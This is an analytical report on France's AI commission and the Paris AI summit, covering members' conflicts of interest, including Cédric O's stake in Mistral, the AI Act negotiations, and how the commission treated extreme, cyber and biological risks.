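Britain had hosted the first summit in this series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it focused on severe risks from the most advanced models. The commission thought that talk of existential risk had dominated that meeting and preferred France's greater emphasis on benefits. Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the aim in Paris was to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She argued that the more people tried AI, the more they would see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than science fiction.

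Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about the risks of rapidly improving systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for the meeting, also thought governments had missed their chance. Vance had the opposite objection, saying he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

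Supporters of the broader agenda could answer that trust in AI was one of the summit's five themes, and that jobs, the environment and access for poorer countries also deserved attention from heads of state. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the opening, argued that policy should be based on science, not science fiction. Less than two weeks before the summit, France had also created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI systems and their safety.

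These points justify a wider agenda, but they do not explain why the safety part was so thin. The declaration praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no binding ones. The result also fell short of the commission's own suggestion to use the Paris summit to agree on the principle of common safety standards and evaluation methods.

### CIANum and her positions in 2026

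Bouverot also took on a role in domestic policy. An undated membership list from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum) names her as co-chair with Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency. The list also includes François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, and several members of parliament. One of them, Senator Patrick Chaize, was working on OPECST's own AI study when Bouverot gave evidence to OPECST in 2024.

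On 20 February 2026 the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the council to form a group on generative AI and human vulnerabilities, with special attention to children. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* lists three co-chairs, the AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina, and six other members. The Élysée, the President's office, published the group's report that autumn. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), dated 10 November, counts 55 hearings and 18 recommendations.

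Bouverot was neither a co-chair nor a member of this group, and she is not among the five council staff and one doctoral student also credited in the CIANum report. She is connected to the group through the council, which chose the experts. Two council members, Villata and Marie Cohen-Skalli, joined the group. As the council's co-chair, Bouverot may have had a say in the selection, but no published document describes one.

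The group studied dangers close to the one Bouverot had raised in 2024, when she compared AI with social networks. It examined emotional dependence on chatbots, habitually leaving one's thinking to AI, and sexual deepfakes, and concluded that users and their families should not bear the burden of protection. Bouverot had put more weight on educating the public. The nine experts of the 2026 group came from universities, public research, medicine and non-profit organisations, whereas seven of the fifteen people on the 2023 commission came from business.

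In 2026 Tokyo Forum introduced Bouverot as chair of the ENS board and the President's special envoy for AI, a broader title than the one she had held for the summit. According to its profile, she also "now advises companies", which are not named. The profile does not mention CIANum. She was therefore doing private advisory work while holding a presidential appointment, as she had sat on company boards while serving on the commission in 2023.

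## Members with commercial interests in AI, and the dispute over them

Bouverot's outside posts were mostly in telecoms and visual effects. Four of the other fourteen members had closer ties to companies that build AI models. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, Joëlle Barral worked for Google, and Arthur Mensch and Cédric O both had a stake in Mistral. The government's list of members identified Mensch as the head of Mistral but described O only as a consultant and former minister, although he had co-founded the company and held shares in it.

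### Meta, Google and Mistral

LeCun was a vice-president of Meta and its chief AI scientist throughout the commission's work. In June 2023 he signed an open letter in which more than 150 business figures warned that the draft AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. A month after his appointment to the commission, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research was counterproductive and that fears of AI destroying humanity were premature. He also wanted developers to release their models openly, as Meta then did.

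These views suited his employer, but they also followed from his scientific work. LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, because they learn about the world through words. The AI researcher Clément Bénesse, interviewed in *Generative AI in 2025* (Reltgen, 2026), explained that LeCun prefers "world models", systems that learn about physical reality, particularly from video. News that LeCun was leaving Meta came out in November 2025, and he then founded a start-up, AMI Labs, to build such models. According to O, the start-up raised €1 billion within weeks with little more than an idea.

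Barral was a scientific director at Google and was still leading research at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2025. She has spoken more in public about AI in health and science than about regulation, and was not prominent in the arguments over open models and extreme risk.

Mensch had the most direct commercial interest, since the commission was considering public support for French AI companies and open models. He was still Mistral's chief executive when he testified to a parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said the company had 1,000 employees, was valued at €12 billion, and was spending €1 billion on research and development that year. He described releasing open models as a way to displace established companies, so openness was also a commercial strategy for Mistral.

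He listed heavier regulation among Europe's disadvantages. He told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, and compared talk of it to religion. He worried more about everyday dependence than about extreme risk, and told the inquiry that people think less as a machine does more for them. Mistral employs about ten designers to work on that problem. He also said that Mistral had no legitimacy to tell the French armed forces how to use its products.

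The other three members from industry had less direct interests. Bernard Charlès was chief executive of Dassault Systèmes, which owns the cloud computing provider Outscale, until January 2024, and remained chairman afterwards. Luc Julia, who helped create the voice assistant Siri before joining Renault, argues that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Nozha Boujemaa, Decathlon's digital trust officer, had been vice-chair of the group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

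### Cédric O and the ethics authority

O was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. Two months after leaving government, he founded a consulting company, Nopeunteo, and became its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). When O testified to the parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026, its chair, Philippe Latombe, described him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, through Nopeunteo, and said he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). The commission finished its deliberations that same month, so for almost all of its work O was advising the government on AI policy while also advising Mistral on its dealings with governments.

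Former French ministers must consult an ethics authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), before taking private work within three years of leaving office. The authority can approve the work, attach conditions or refuse. It ruled on O's plans at least six times, from *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* to *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024*. French newspapers reported the main condition, which barred him for three years from lobbying or otherwise approaching ministers who had served with him and officials who had worked under him.

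Élisabeth Borne had been labour minister while O was in government, so the condition applied to contact with her. As prime minister, she nevertheless appointed him to the commission. Accepting her invitation is different from lobbying her, but it gave O a recognised way to advise a government he was not allowed to lobby.

Two of the six cases reached the authority while the commission was at work. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerned La Plateforme, a training organisation, and its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerned Artefact, a data and AI consultancy. His possible conflicts therefore extended beyond Mistral.

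In June 2024, Electron Libre reported that the authority had confirmed opening a file on O. Opening a file does not establish that he broke any rule. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale's law committee, a member asked the authority's president about press reports that some of its decisions had seemed too permissive. The example was a former digital minister who had become a shareholder, a description that fits O.

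By May 2026 O was running another AI company, with about thirty employees. It adapts other developers' models into educational products and sells them directly to parents. Latombe asked him to declare any interests that might influence his evidence. O mentioned co-founding Mistral and starting the new company, but did not say whether he still owned Mistral shares.

### The argument over the AI Act

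The original draft of the AI Act mainly regulated uses of AI. The main dispute in the autumn 2023 negotiations was whether makers of general-purpose models should have obligations regardless of how customers used the models. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. O warned that the proposed rules could kill Mistral.

In November, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct for model makers instead of binding rules. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, accused Mistral of lobbying for itself rather than the general interest. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. All makers of general-purpose models would have to document them, with some exemptions for open models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations would also need risk assessments and safety testing.

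The French government had its own reasons to protect Mistral, a promising French company, and Germany and Italy agreed with France's position. Mistral's lobbying therefore does not prove that the company determined that position. But two people with a stake in Mistral were advising the government on AI while it negotiated.

At the 2026 hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, told O that his position seemed to have changed between his time as a minister and his time at Mistral. He answered that it had not changed at all, and that the rules he opposed had entered the text only in September 2023. The European Parliament had voted for obligations on foundation models in June 2023, earlier than he said but still a year after he left government.

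He also claimed that developers need authorisation to train models above the computing threshold, but the Act requires them to notify the European Commission, not to get its permission. He said the threshold was a burden on smaller companies but no problem for one like Mistral, which had raised a lot of money. This was a more modest claim than his warning in 2023, when Mistral was small.

O supported some rules that could cost him money. He wanted stricter rules for some high-risk uses of AI, including children's products like his own, and regretted that the EU was delaying them. But he objected to regulating models themselves, and borrowed Julia's example that the law does not regulate hammers but does forbid hitting people with them. Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

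### The rules on members' interests

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission described its principles as expertise, collegiality, consultation and independence. The main replies to critics of its membership are that the government appointed members in a personal capacity and that, according to the commission, open, adversarial discussion among people with different expertise made its work more objective. Anyone proposing a measure that helped only Google or Mistral would have had to persuade a trade unionist, several academics and other companies' executives.

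Collegial discussion works less well when several members' interests coincide. For example, Meta and Mistral both released open models, and representatives of both had opposed parts of the AI Act. Serving in a personal capacity also did not remove O's or Mensch's financial interest in Mistral, since a shareholding is personal.

The usual safeguards are declarations of interest, in which members disclose to colleagues and the public what they could gain, and recusal, in which a member withdraws from a discussion. The commission's report contains no declarations and records no recusals. France's 2013 transparency law requires declarations from ministers, members of parliament and many senior officials, but it does not name members of temporary advisory commissions. Members may have disclosed their interests privately to the government or to each other, but readers could not learn from the report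 that O had co-founded Mistral, even though the commission discussed the company's models by name.

### The counter-report's case

The campaign group Pause IA criticised the commission's membership in the fourth part of its counter-report. It argued that the government had let industry dominate and had appointed no specialist in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In its view, the commission played down the risks as a result. Pause IA had no access to the deliberations, so it could compare the list of members with the published text but could not observe how the members had influenced the text.

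Its point about expertise is largely correct. Boujemaa had worked on trustworthy AI and Gaël Varoquaux on machine learning, but none of the fifteen was known mainly for studying severe risks from advanced models. The claim about dominance is weaker, because members from industry were a minority, and Decathlon and Renault do not sell AI models. Whether the third claim is correct depends on what the commission wrote.

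### How the report treated extreme risks

The commission answered "No" under the heading "Should we be afraid of AI?", but added that people should be vigilant, as with any tool. It compared present worries to the old fear that fast trains would blind their passengers, though it acknowledged that railways had caused serious accidents. It called the prospect of AI threatening humanity "hypothetical" and said that this prospect should not determine France's whole approach.

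The same chapter confuses two documents. The commission described a declaration from spring 2023 that called preventing human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that statement in May. But the footnote cites a March letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.

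The difference matters because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement. A reader who followed the footnote would find a demand for a pause, and might not learn that industry leaders had themselves warned of extinction. The mistake supports Pause IA's complaint about missing expertise more than its complaint about industry influence. Demis Hassabis, one of the signatories, worked for the same company as Barral, so working for a large AI company did not imply dismissing that risk.

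Other passages count against the accusation. The commission included "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident" in a diagram of AI's risks. It expected machines to surpass humans in many areas, gradually and at an uncertain pace, and called for action to limit the dangers. It wrote that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. It also wanted tougher measures against dominant technology companies, which could have hurt Google and Meta.

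These warnings are brief, however. The commission did not explain what critical emergent behaviour would involve. Its description of a bad future covers weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated wealth, but not people losing control of AI systems. It proposed spending €15 million over five years on its evaluation recommendation, less than 0.1% of the €27 billion plan.

### Evaluation without a single safety office

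The counter-report also objected to the commission's rejection of a French "AI Safety Office", a phrase the commission used when discussing who should enforce the AI Act. The commission argued that a single authority would make the French system less resilient and discourage sector regulators from developing their own expertise. For example, an X-ray machine that uses AI is still a medical device, so health regulators need to understand it. The commission preferred several authorities with shared technical support, and it wanted auditors independent of the companies selling AI.

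Others had recently recommended a more centralised system. The CSNP, an advisory body on digital and postal affairs that includes members of parliament, asked for an independent national AI authority in its *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024). Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) proposed a single authority the same month. Companies largely finance the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, so rejecting the idea was not simply the business position.

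On 31 January 2025 the government created INESIA, an evaluation institute, as a network of existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team of digital experts. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together. INESIA studies and tests AI systems but has no regulatory powers. In September 2025 the government proposed dividing enforcement of the AI Act among existing authorities. Both arrangements fit the commission's preference for spreading responsibility, although INESIA also gave France a body with safety in its remit.

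### Cyberattacks and biological weapons since 2024

The commission saw no sign that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided defenders used it too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign. Laurent Daudet, one of the experts Reltgen interviewed, concluded that small teams could now operate on a previously unthinkable scale. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Latombe asked Mensch about the model a month later.

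In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers can clearly do more with AI than the commission's calm tone suggested. The commission's prediction about the long-term balance between attackers and defenders could still prove right, because it depended on defenders keeping up.

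The commission wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It relied on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which teams planned hypothetical attacks. Teams with a chatbot and the internet did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. The study tested models from 2023 and did not involve laboratory work.

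Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But in September 2026 Anthropic treated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. The commission's judgement was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is no longer safe to apply to the strongest models.

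This also weakens part of the commission's case for open models. It argued that restricting them would not reduce the risk of disinformation and fake intimate images, because widely available models could already produce both. It also found no evidence that open models pose greater biological or cyber risks. Neither argument justifies releasing a much more capable model, which its developer could not recall once people had downloaded it.
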